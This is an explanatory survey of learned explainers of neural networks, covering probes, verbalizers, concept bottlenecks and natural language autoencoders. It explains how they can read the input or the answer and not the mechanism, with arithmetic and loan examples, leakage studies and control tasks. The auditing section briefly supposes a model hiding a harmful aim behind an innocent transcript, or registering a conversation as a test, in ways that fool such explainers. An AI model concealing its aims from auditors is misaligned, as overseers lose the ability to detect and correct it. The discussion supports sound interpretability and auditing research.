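# Learned explainers of neural networks: when they read the mechanism and when they read the answer

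## What a learned explainer is and what it might be reading

A learned explainer is a model that turns the internal numbers of another model, called the target model, into a concept, label or sentence that a person can understand. Researchers build explainers because neural networks, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, work by long chains of arithmetic on numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the steps that the finished network follows. Explainers are hard to judge because an explainer can give a correct account of the target model without reading how that model reached its result.

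### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks) and outputs a score for every token that might come next. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. At each position, the model passes a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for a given input.

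The vector at a given position, followed from layer to layer, is the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI models, write it as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

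$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the token itself. $a_k$ is the output of the attention module in layer $k$, which brings in information from other token positions, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately.

At the bottom of the stack, the stream encodes little more than the current token. At the top, one multiplication by a fixed matrix turns it into the scores for the next token. So what an explainer can find depends on the layer and position its activation comes from. But each layer adds to the stream, and earlier contents remain unless a later layer cancels them. A single activation from the middle of the stack can therefore hold part of the question, part of the working and an early version of the answer.

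A fairly small model might have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Given a simple sum that takes up six tokens, it produces 192 activations, or close to 800,000 numbers.

### Four kinds of explainer

To train the simplest sort of explainer, a researcher runs the target model on many inputs, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position for each one, and pairs it with a label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the target model as a function $f$ and its activation at layer $l$ as $f_l(x)$. The explainer is a second function, $g$, that maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted property $\hat{z}$. Training adjusts $g$, but not $f$, to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests $g$ on pairs not used in training.

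Researchers usually derive the labels from the input alone. If the inputs are expressions of the form $a \times b - c$ and the label is the product $a \times b$, the researcher multiplies the two numbers in the text. The label is therefore the same whether or not the target model ever formed that product.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts one property from an activation $h$. It is often linear, with the form $\hat{z} = Wh + b$. The researcher chooses the property in advance, and the probe outputs only a value for that property.

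A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations as input and produces text about them. Some verbalizers also take a question, such as "What number did the model compute first?" Researchers train these on triples of activation, question and answer, and they know the answers from the text that produced the activations.

In a concept bottleneck, information from the activation can reach the final output only through a set of concepts, each with a strength. A person can inspect which concepts are active. Researchers either write the list of concepts themselves or let training find one.

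A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer with a second model, the reconstructor, which must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the two together to match the rebuilt activation to the original as closely as possible, so the main stage of training needs no labels.

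### One sum, four sources

Suppose the target model receives the input "12 × 3 − 6 =" and outputs 30. This input-output pair is the model's behaviour. The mechanism is the intermediate quantities that the model computes and uses to produce its output, and how each affects the next. In the obvious mechanism, the model multiplies 12 by 3, gets 36 as an intermediate value, and subtracts 6.

Mechanisms other than the obvious one can also give 30. Since 6 is 3 × 2, a model could subtract 2 from 12 and multiply the result by 3, without ever computing 36. It could also have memorised the answer from its training text. The behaviour is the same in all these cases. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives a similar example, (3 + 4) × 2, where the natural algorithm produces seven as an intermediate value that appears in neither the input nor the output. A model that does such sums without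 writing out the steps probably represents seven somewhere, but the sum alone does not guarantee it.

Suppose an explainer takes an activation from the middle of the target model and outputs "it computed 36". This output may well be correct, and it has four possible sources.

The explainer might be reading the intermediate value. The activation encodes 36 because the target model computed it, and the explainer translates that part of the activation into words. People generally hope for this when they use an explainer.

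Another is the input text. The activation still encodes 12, 3, 6 and the two operations, so the explainer can recover the problem and do the multiplication itself. This is input recovery, and it works just as well on a target model that never multiplied anything.

An explainer can also get the right label from the target model's final answer alone. Suppose every arithmetic problem in the explainer's training set ended in "minus 6". Every answer of 30 would then have a label of 36, and every answer of 42 a label of 48, so an explainer could get every label right by predicting the target model's answer and adding 6. An explainer uses an answer shortcut when it predicts the target model's answer and outputs whatever label usually goes with it.

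The remaining source is the explainer's own knowledge, since a verbalizer is a language model with many facts and habits of its own. If it is asked "What did the model get when it multiplied 12 by 3?", it can work out the answer from the question, even if the activation is blank. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which the input alone does not determine the answer. The input mentions a person called Alice, and the verbalizer must report her country of origin. It may find the country in the target model's activations, or it may recover only the name and fill in the country from what it learned about Alice in its own training.

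An explainer can combine these sources. Input recovery needs some knowledge of arithmetic to get from 12 and 3 to 36, and a real explainer may use a faint trace of the intermediate value and get the rest from the other sources. The four sources still yield different values when the target model does something unexpected. The table shows the intermediate value each source would yield in four cases, for the explainer whose training sums all ended in "minus 6".

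| What the target model did | From the intermediate value | From the input text, or a question that names the product | From the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Slipped in the multiplication: 38, then 32 | 38 | 36 | 38 |
| Slipped in the subtraction: 36, then 31 | 36 | 36 | 37 |
| 12 − 2 = 10, then 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 | 36 | 36 |

If a test includes only sums that the target model solves correctly and in the obvious way, every case is like the top row of the table, where all the sources yield the same number. Including one kind of mistake is not enough to tell the sources apart. If the target model makes a mistake in the multiplication, the intermediate value no longer matches the number implied by the input text, but it still matches the one implied by the final answer. The table also cannot separate input recovery from the explainer's own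 knowledge. Testing that would require swapping in an activation from an unrelated input and checking whether the explainer still outputs 36.

The most awkward error is in the bottom row, where "It computed 36" is correct arithmetic but a false statement about the target model. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it states what the target model actually represented and used, so this one is not faithful. They call it confabulation when a fluent explanation has content that the activation does not support.

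Li and colleagues use the term privileged information for what one can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting it. In this example, the target model's use of 10 as an intermediate value is privileged, but the number 36 is not, since anyone who sees the sum can work it out. An explainer that relies only on the input text will never report the 10.

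### Present, used, described

People who read an explainer's output tend to slide between three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest is that the information is present in the activation. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this exact by treating probing as an estimate of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another. Write $X$ for the input, $H$ for the target model's internal representation of it and $Z$ for the property of interest. A result called the data-processing inequality then gives

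$$I(Z; H) \le I(Z; X)$$

Processing an input cannot add information about $Z$. Pimentel and colleagues also show that, under a mild assumption, the word representations of common language models contain exactly as much information about $Z$ as the original sentence does.

In this sense, the product 36 is present in any activation that preserves the text "12 × 3 − 6", even if no layer has multiplied anything, because the text completely determines it. This definition also doesn't distinguish a probe that finds a property from one that learns to compute it. Most researchers want presence to mean that a simple reader, such as a linear probe, can extract the value. They then check how much the probe itself contributes by using control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary.

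A stronger claim is that the target model uses the information. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the target model, so a good probe score doesn't show whether the target model uses the property in its predictions. Barez and colleagues add that activations can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer reads. For example, a target model might write 36 into its residual stream and still recall the answer, 30, from memory. To find out whether the model uses the 36, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation and observing the output. If replacing 36 with 40 changes the answer from 30 to 34, then a later computation subtracts 6 from that value.

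Some philosophers hold that a system represents information only if it uses that information. Harding, for example, requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's criteria and objects that a definition tied to one task is less general and therefore explains less. However "representation" is defined, "the activation encodes 36" and "the model uses 36" are different findings that require different experiments.

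The strongest claim is that the explanation describes how the target model got its result. "It multiplied 12 by 3, got 36 and subtracted 6" describes a sequence of steps in which one depends on another. Those steps take place over several layers and perhaps several token positions, while most explainers receive activations from a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their NLAs read out what an activation encodes at one point and currently give no insight into the algorithms that a model implements. For that reason, Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a variant meant to explain what happens between one layer and a later one. An explainer that receives a single activation can still output a sentence about a whole procedure, but evidence that the sentence is right about one intermediate number does not show that the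 rest of it is right.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, draw much the same distinctions for a slightly harder piece of arithmetic. Their target model receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must output the digit of $N$ at that position when one writes $N$ in base $B$. The textbook formula is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

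For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder when 15 is divided by 16 is also 15. The candidate intermediate values from the formula are $B^D$, the quotient and the rounded quotient. Darade and Thorat ask three questions in turn, where a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next: whether the model can solve the task, whether its activations represent those values, and whether it uses them to produce its answer.

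### What an auditor needs to know

These distinctions matter in practice because developers have started to use explainers in audits, which look for unwanted behaviour or hidden aims in a model, often before its release. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has used NLAs in this way. An auditor already has the transcript, which contains everything the model received and wrote. An explainer that recovers the input repeats what the auditor has just read, and one that predicts the answer adds little to running the model. An explainer is useful to the auditor when the model's internal state differs from what the transcript shows.

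An auditor may want to know whether a model internally represents a conversation as a test. Many test conversations look like tests to any attentive reader, so an explainer that reconstructs the conversation and draws the natural conclusion will report "this is a test" whether or not the target model represented it that way. If a model hid a harmful aim behind an innocent transcript, the same explainer would report that the aim was innocent. Both errors match what the transcript already suggests, so the explainer's report looks like independent evidence even though it only repeats what the transcript suggests.

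Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activation and describe structure that is not there. They speculate that it is less able to do this than a model that answers questions given the whole transcript, because it receives only a single activation. That is a sensible reason for some optimism, although one activation can carry much information about the preceding text.

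How much an auditor has to establish depends on the job. A filter that flags dangerous conversations needs only information that is present and reliably readable, and Barez and colleagues accept probes for that purpose. Even a shortcut is enough for a filter, as long as the pattern behind it holds. Predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs requires more. If the target model in the example gets its answer through the intermediate value 10, it relies on dividing the number to be subtracted by the multiplier. That division gives a whole number for 12 × 3 − 6 but a fraction for 12 × 5 − 6, which the model may handle less well. An auditor who had accepted "it computed 36" would have no reason to expect that difficulty.

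## How training rewards an explainer for carrying the answer

Training adjusts an explainer until its outputs match the labels. If the target model's answer usually predicts the label and is easier to extract from the activation than the concept itself, an explainer that carries the answer will match more labels than one that reads the concept. This can happen even with clean labels and plenty of data.

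### Why accuracy cannot separate the two

By the data-processing inequality, an activation $h$ can hold no more information about a concept $C$ than the input $x$ does: $I(C; h) \le I(C; x)$. A good enough reader of the input text could therefore predict $C$ as well as any explainer, so a high score doesn't show that the target model did any of the computation needed to infer $C$.

The answer is especially easy to extract from $h$. At the last layer and last token position, a single matrix multiplication turns $h$ into the next-token scores, so a linear probe can learn a one-token answer. Much of the answer can often be read the same way some layers earlier.

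An explainer of a late activation thus has two routes to the label. It can extract the concept, with some error rate $\varepsilon$, or it can read the answer, which gives the wrong label at rate $\delta$, the share of cases in which concept and answer disagree. A concept reader has accuracy $1 - \varepsilon$ and an answer reader has accuracy $1 - \delta$, so training for accuracy selects the answer reader whenever $\delta < \varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is zero, a perfect concept reader and a perfect answer reader give the same output on every case, so they can't be distinguished by collecting more data of the same kind.

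Suppose a target model approves or refuses loan applications, and an explainer must report whether the applicant's income is below a threshold. In 950 of 1,000 applications, the concept and the answer agree because the model refuses people with low incomes and approves the rest. In the other 50 they disagree, for example because the model refused someone who earns enough but has missed payments, or approved someone who earns little but has a guarantor. The concept reader is wrong on 6% of the applications in each group.

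| Explainer | Right on the 950 agreements | Right on the 50 disagreements | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the answer | 950 | 0 | 950 (95%) |
| Reads the concept, with 6% error | 893 | 47 | 940 (94%) |

The answer reader scores one percentage point higher overall, so training rewards it more. On a test set of this size, that difference is barely larger than sampling noise, and nobody would suspect from the overall scores that the two explainers do different things. But on the 50 disagreements, the answer reader gets none right and the other explainer gets about 47. Those 50 are also the cases where someone is most likely to want an explanation. For example, when a person with a good income is refused a loan and asks why, the answer reader wrongly reports a low income.

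Giving one explainer both signals doesn't help much. They conflict in 104 cases: the 57 agreements where the concept reading is wrong, and the 47 disagreements where it is right. Following the answer is right more often, so the most accurate way to combine the two is to ignore the concept reading. Under a training loss that scores probabilities, the best explainer still outputs the answer's label in all 104 cases, but with only 55% confidence. The concept reading then affects the explainer's confidence but not the label that a person reads.

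The problem also gets worse as target models improve at tasks where the concept should determine the answer. They make fewer mistakes, so the answer disagrees with the concept less often, which lowers $\delta$ and makes the answer a better predictor of the label. One countermeasure is to add more disagreements to the training data. If disagreements made up 20% of the data, the answer reader would score 80% and the concept reader would still score about 94%.

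### Two baselines and a disagreement set

One test is to compare the explainer with an answer-only baseline, which learns from the same labels but receives the target model's answer in place of the activation. In the loan example the baseline scores 95%, so a score of 95% from the real explainer is no evidence that it reads anything besides the answer. The baseline should also receive the probabilities of the other possible answers, because a late activation carries them too, and a narrow refusal may go with different concepts than a firm one.

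An input-only baseline receives the text instead. When the concept is a fact about the text, such as the applicant's stated income, the inequality above means that no explainer can beat a perfect text reader. The comparison is more informative for facts about the target model, such as whether it computed 36 or 10 as an intermediate step toward 30. The input also determines such facts, but a text reader would have to imitate the target model to work them out. If an explainer with activations does much better than a strong text reader, the activations made the fact easier to get. Conditional probing formalizes this comparison for probes by measuring what an activation adds to a baseline.

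The third test scores the explainer only on cases where the concept and the answer disagree. The 50 loans are such a set, but an explainer could get all 50 right by recovering the stated income from the activation and comparing it with the threshold. To rule that out, the set needs cases where the target model misread the text. For example, an application might give a good monthly salary that the model treats as yearly, and the model might approve the loan anyway because there is a guarantor. The text and the answer both suggest an adequate income, but the model registered a low one, so only an explainer that reads the model's own state will report "low". These cases are hard to label because the labeler has to know what the model registered, which the text doesn't show.

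### Answers encoded in a choice of features

Researchers met the same problem before anyone trained language models to describe activations. A popular way to explain a classifier, around 2018, was to train a second network, called a selector, to pick the few input features that matter in each case. A predictor then had to name the class from those features, with everything else masked. In L2X and INVASE, two methods of this kind, training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to maximise

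$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the selection, $m(x,s)$ is the input with the unselected features masked, and $R(s)$ penalises long selections.

The selector sees the whole input, so it can work out the class and encode it in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows L2X doing this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The selector picked a single pixel per image, and the predictor named the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's value carries very little information about the digit, but the predictor can identify the digit from the pixel's location if training settles on one location per digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the class and there are no more classes than features, the best selector under this objective never picks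 more than one feature.

They also prove that such selectors leave out what they call control flow features, which determine which other features matter. Their example is a patient with chest pain. If the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, doctors should look at cardiac imaging. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to pick the right image but leave troponin out of its selection, because the predictor can infer whether the level was abnormal from which image was picked. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends these results to any number of classes, without requiring each branch to use different features.

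One way to test for this is to feed the selected features to the original classifier, which can't use the code. But that classifier has never seen mostly blank images, so its behaviour on them may mean little. A test called ROAR solves this problem by retraining a classifier on the masked inputs, but the new classifier can learn the code. EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains an evaluator on inputs where a coin flip decides whether each feature stays. The pattern of these masks carries no information about the class, so the evaluator has to learn what the visible values imply. *Don't be fooled* (2023) recommends training evaluators on randomly masked inputs for the same reason.

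The effect on the MNIST scores was large. BASE-X is a jointly trained control, and REAL-X is Jethani and colleagues' remedy, which trains the predictor on random masks as well.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing would give. On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, the three jointly trained methods scored at least 73% with their own predictors and between 51% and 54% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time.

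EVAL-X has not held up as a complete test. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, beat it with a simple scheme for movie reviews. They took the classifier's prediction, positive or negative, and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. These highlights depend on nothing about the classifier except its answer. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. The scheme works because it encodes the answer in words that ordinarily indicate that label, so the evaluator can't tell that a word like "terrible" was picked to match the answer.

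Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply the definition that earlier work lacked. Let $x_v$ be the features that an explanation shows, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ the event that the method selected exactly those features. An explanation encodes if, with positive probability, it shows features for which

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

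The method's choice of features gives information about the label beyond the values of those features. The paper's simplest example has three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label copies $a$ with 90% probability, and otherwise it copies $b$ with 90% probability. Suppose a method shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. A reader who knows the method can predict the label 90% of the time. The shown value alone supports only 70%, because half the time that coin has nothing to do with the label. The other 20 points come from $c$, which the explanation never shows but the reader can infer from which coin was chosen.

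Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score. EVAL-X is better because no encoding explanation can get its highest possible score. But most people want short explanations, and when a limit on length makes that score unattainable, EVAL-X can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. In the coin example, it ranks the encoding method above one that always shows $c$. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a weighted estimate of the extra dependence from the EVAL-X score. With a large enough weight, it ranks every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one.

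They re-examined REAL-X with this score and found that it encodes too. They gave it images in which a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and let it select only one patch. On every image, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. They also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to judge movie reviews and list all the words it had relied on. Each review contained one adjective describing the writer's day and one describing the movie, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the movie but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

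STRIPE-X depends on learned estimates of several probabilities, and errors in them can raise or lower its scores. It also applies only to explanations that are subsets of the input. Puli and colleagues point out that a subset can be honest and still not show how a model got from those words to its answer, and they leave free-text explanations to future work. Explainers of activations can develop a code in the same way. Whenever a second model learns to interpret an explainer's outputs, training can turn any freedom in those outputs into a channel for the answer.

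### Leakage through concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is meant to close that channel. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the model as $f(g(x))$. The function $g$ maps an input, such as a knee X-ray, to values for named concepts, such as bone spurs, and $f$ predicts the severity of arthritis from those values alone. Since $f$ receives only the concept values, they should explain the prediction.

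But $g$ outputs real numbers. Suppose bone spurs are either present or absent, and the bottleneck passes on 0.91 for one patient and 0.97 for another. Both values mean "present", and $f$ can still learn that 0.97 goes with severe arthritis. Joint training encourages this, because it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_C(g(x), c)$$

and a small shift in a concept's value costs little in the second term while it can lower the first. This is leakage: the concept values carry information about the answer that the concepts themselves do not.

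Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether concepts carry the answer by training models on knee X-rays with only one of ten clinical concepts at a time. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50 on the severity grade, while a predictor given the true value of the same single concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42, only slightly better than the models with one, which is hard to explain unless the single slot carried information about the grade beyond the concept itself. Models that learned the concepts first, without seeing the grade, had errors much closer to those of the predictor given true values, so separate training appeared to solve the problem.

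Training concepts separately from the task at best partly prevents them from carrying the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's outputs. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and a predictor that used them could only guess. The second network still got 69% right. The first network's confidence that an image isn't a 4 depends on how far the image is from anything 4-like, and that distance varies with the digit, so its outputs carried some information about parity even though it hadn't been trained to provide any.

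Mahinpei and colleagues tried two more remedies. The first was to give the bottleneck a spare slot for whatever the named concepts miss. In a toy task with three independent concepts, two of them labelled, the spare slot did not reliably capture the third, and the labelled slots kept leaking. The second was to train the concepts to be uncorrelated with one another, which failed because uncorrelated values can still share a good deal of information.

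Later work offers better measurements. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score each concept by how much more its predicted value $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the label than its true value $c_i$ does:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and a companion score measures leakage between the concepts. Ordinary accuracy can miss this leakage. On a synthetic image task, two models predicted both the concepts and the final label with perfect accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model kept its label accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. The second model had been relying on extra information in its predicted concept values, which the true values did not contain. CTL distinguished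 the two models without any replacement, and across eight datasets it correlated with the drop in performance from replacement at between 0.49 and 0.84.

Other tests for leakage take less work. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts as leakage any accuracy above the best that a predictor could achieve with the true concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) predicts the label from the concepts least correlated with it, which should work poorly if those concepts contain no leaked information.

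All of these tests check for the answer only in the concept values, so they can miss a model that gets it elsewhere. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed CTL for four bottleneck designs. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth bypasses its concepts and predicts the label directly from the image, yet it had the best score, 0.0017. Parisini and colleagues also warn that a model may still leak even if it passes the test of replacing its concepts with true values, particularly if its concepts are long vectors and its training included such replacements.

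The bluntest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to the predictor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way to limit how much information gets through. Rounding removes the fine gradations, and Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores near zero for such models on every dataset they tried. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal about the input.

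Rounding can also greatly reduce accuracy, because lists of concepts are rarely complete in practice. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is therefore benign, and even necessary. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model with 500 extra unlabelled activations got 73.3% of species right, against 47.6% for a model built to leak as little as possible, and it recognised the concepts almost equally well. The method depends on an extra loss term that trains the model to predict well when the true concepts replace its own. With that term, the leaky model responded properly to corrections, and on average 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted activations for a species were also in the low-leakage model's top five. Without the term, the overlap was 2.0.

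This is a good argument for using such a model, but it gives less reason to trust the model's explanation, because about 26 points of accuracy came from something the concept list doesn't name. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage predicts worse and explains no more. That seems right as long as the person reading the concepts knows the list is partial. An auditor who takes the active concepts as the reasons for a decision would be wrong in exactly the cases where the unnamed part decided it. The same question arises for Predictive Concept Decoders, which pass a target model's activations through a bottleneck of concepts to predict its behaviour.

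### Explanations that give the answer away

Another tradition scores an explanation by its simulatability, which is how well it helps a reader, called the simulator, predict the target model's output. An explanation can score well just by leaking that output. For example, "The model refused the loan because the income was too low" lets any simulator predict a refusal, whether or not income affected the decision.

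Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the target model's output from the explanation alone. They measure how much adding the explanation to the input improves the simulator's predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, and average the two results with equal weight.

In an invented example of 1,000 cases, 900 explanations leak and improve the simulator's accuracy by 28 points, while the other 100 don't leak and lower it by 5. The plain average is a gain of 24.7 points, but the adjusted score is 11.5, halfway between 28 and −5. The adjustment stops a large number of leaking explanations from dominating the score, but they still get half the weight. The other half goes to the smaller group, which may contain very few cases. A good explanation may also count as leaking,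 since a full account of how a model reached its answer normally implies the answer.

Automated versions use a language model as the simulator, and some avoid the leak by withholding explanations during the test. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché, Jacovi and colleagues first give the simulator a description of the task and, optionally, the most important concepts for each class. They then show it examples with the target model's predictions and, optionally, the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, the simulator predicts the target model's outputs on new examples without any explanations. A concept method does well if the earlier explanations help the simulator make these predictions.

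Language models make this cheap. Poché and colleagues spent about seven dollars running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a 1999 technique that breaks activations into additive parts, performed best overall.

Withholding the explanation stops it from leaking the answer directly, but the score then measures only what a method's explanations teach on average. It doesn't measure whether the explanation of one particular decision was true, which is what an auditor usually needs to know.

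Simulatability also measures only how well a simulator predicts the model's output, even when the explanation doesn't leak the answer. A simulator told that a model solves 12 × 3 − 6 by multiplying first will correctly predict 30, even if the model actually starts by subtracting 2 from 12. The false explanation lowers the score only if the test includes problems where the model's actual method gives a wrong answer.

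## Probe capacity and control tasks

Training rewards a probe for matching its labels, whether the target model computed the property or the probe did. A probe with more capacity, meaning that it can learn a wider range of functions, can do more of the computation itself. Researchers have tried to separate the probe's contribution from the target model's in several ways, and some have argued that the separation makes no sense.

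### What a hidden layer adds

For a property with several possible labels, a linear probe has the form

$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ and the constants $b$ turn the activation $h$ into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer adds a step in between. Leaving out the constants, it is

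$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

Here $W_1$ computes a set of intermediate sums, called hidden units, $g$ replaces every negative sum with zero, and $W_2$ computes the scores from the result. For an activation of 1,024 numbers and 45 possible labels, the linear probe has about 46,000 parameters, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

Suppose an activation stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, and the property is whether they differ. A linear probe can't detect this, because any weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ has the same total over the two cases where they differ as over the two where they match. The sum therefore can't be positive whenever they differ and negative whenever they match. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, because $g(a-b) + g(b-a)$, where $g$ is the ReLU function, is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The MLP probe gets every case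 right even if the target model never compared the bits.

In the same way, a large enough probe could learn to multiply 12 by 3 from an activation that stores only the two numbers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an activation that preserves the whole input.

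### A task with random answers

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task that the target model can't have solved. Their target model was ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers on top of its word vectors. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb.

To build the control task, they drew one tag at random for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary), with tags that are common in real text drawn more often. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag. If "run" drew "adverb", it was labeled an adverb in every training and test sentence. They then trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same activations, using these labels instead of the real ones.

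Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it the random tags. The probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its activation and remembering the tag that went with it. For words that never came up in training, it can only guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. The MLP with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its million extra parameters raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones.

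Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, finding each word's grammatical parent in the sentence (a subject's parent, for instance, is usually its verb). In the control version, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. For this task, the closest equivalent of a linear probe is a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words.

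| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parents | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parents | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Parents | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on the tags and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it mostly did not help. On the parents task the MLPs were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. Choosing the most selective probe can therefore mean missing information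 that the representation contains.

The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found separate signs of "name" and "plural" in the activation and combined them itself. If so, this is a real case of the two-bit example.

### Comparing layers

Several studies found that probes tag words slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But probes on the second layer are more selective, which suggests that the second layer represents them better.

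| Activations | Real tags | Selectivity (linear probe) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word, which is usually enough to predict the tag. At the second layer, the probe has to rely more on information ELMo derived from context. This is plausible, but from the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random ones. The whole gain in selectivity therefore came from lower accuracy on the control task, which shows that selectivity can rise without the property becoming any easier to read.

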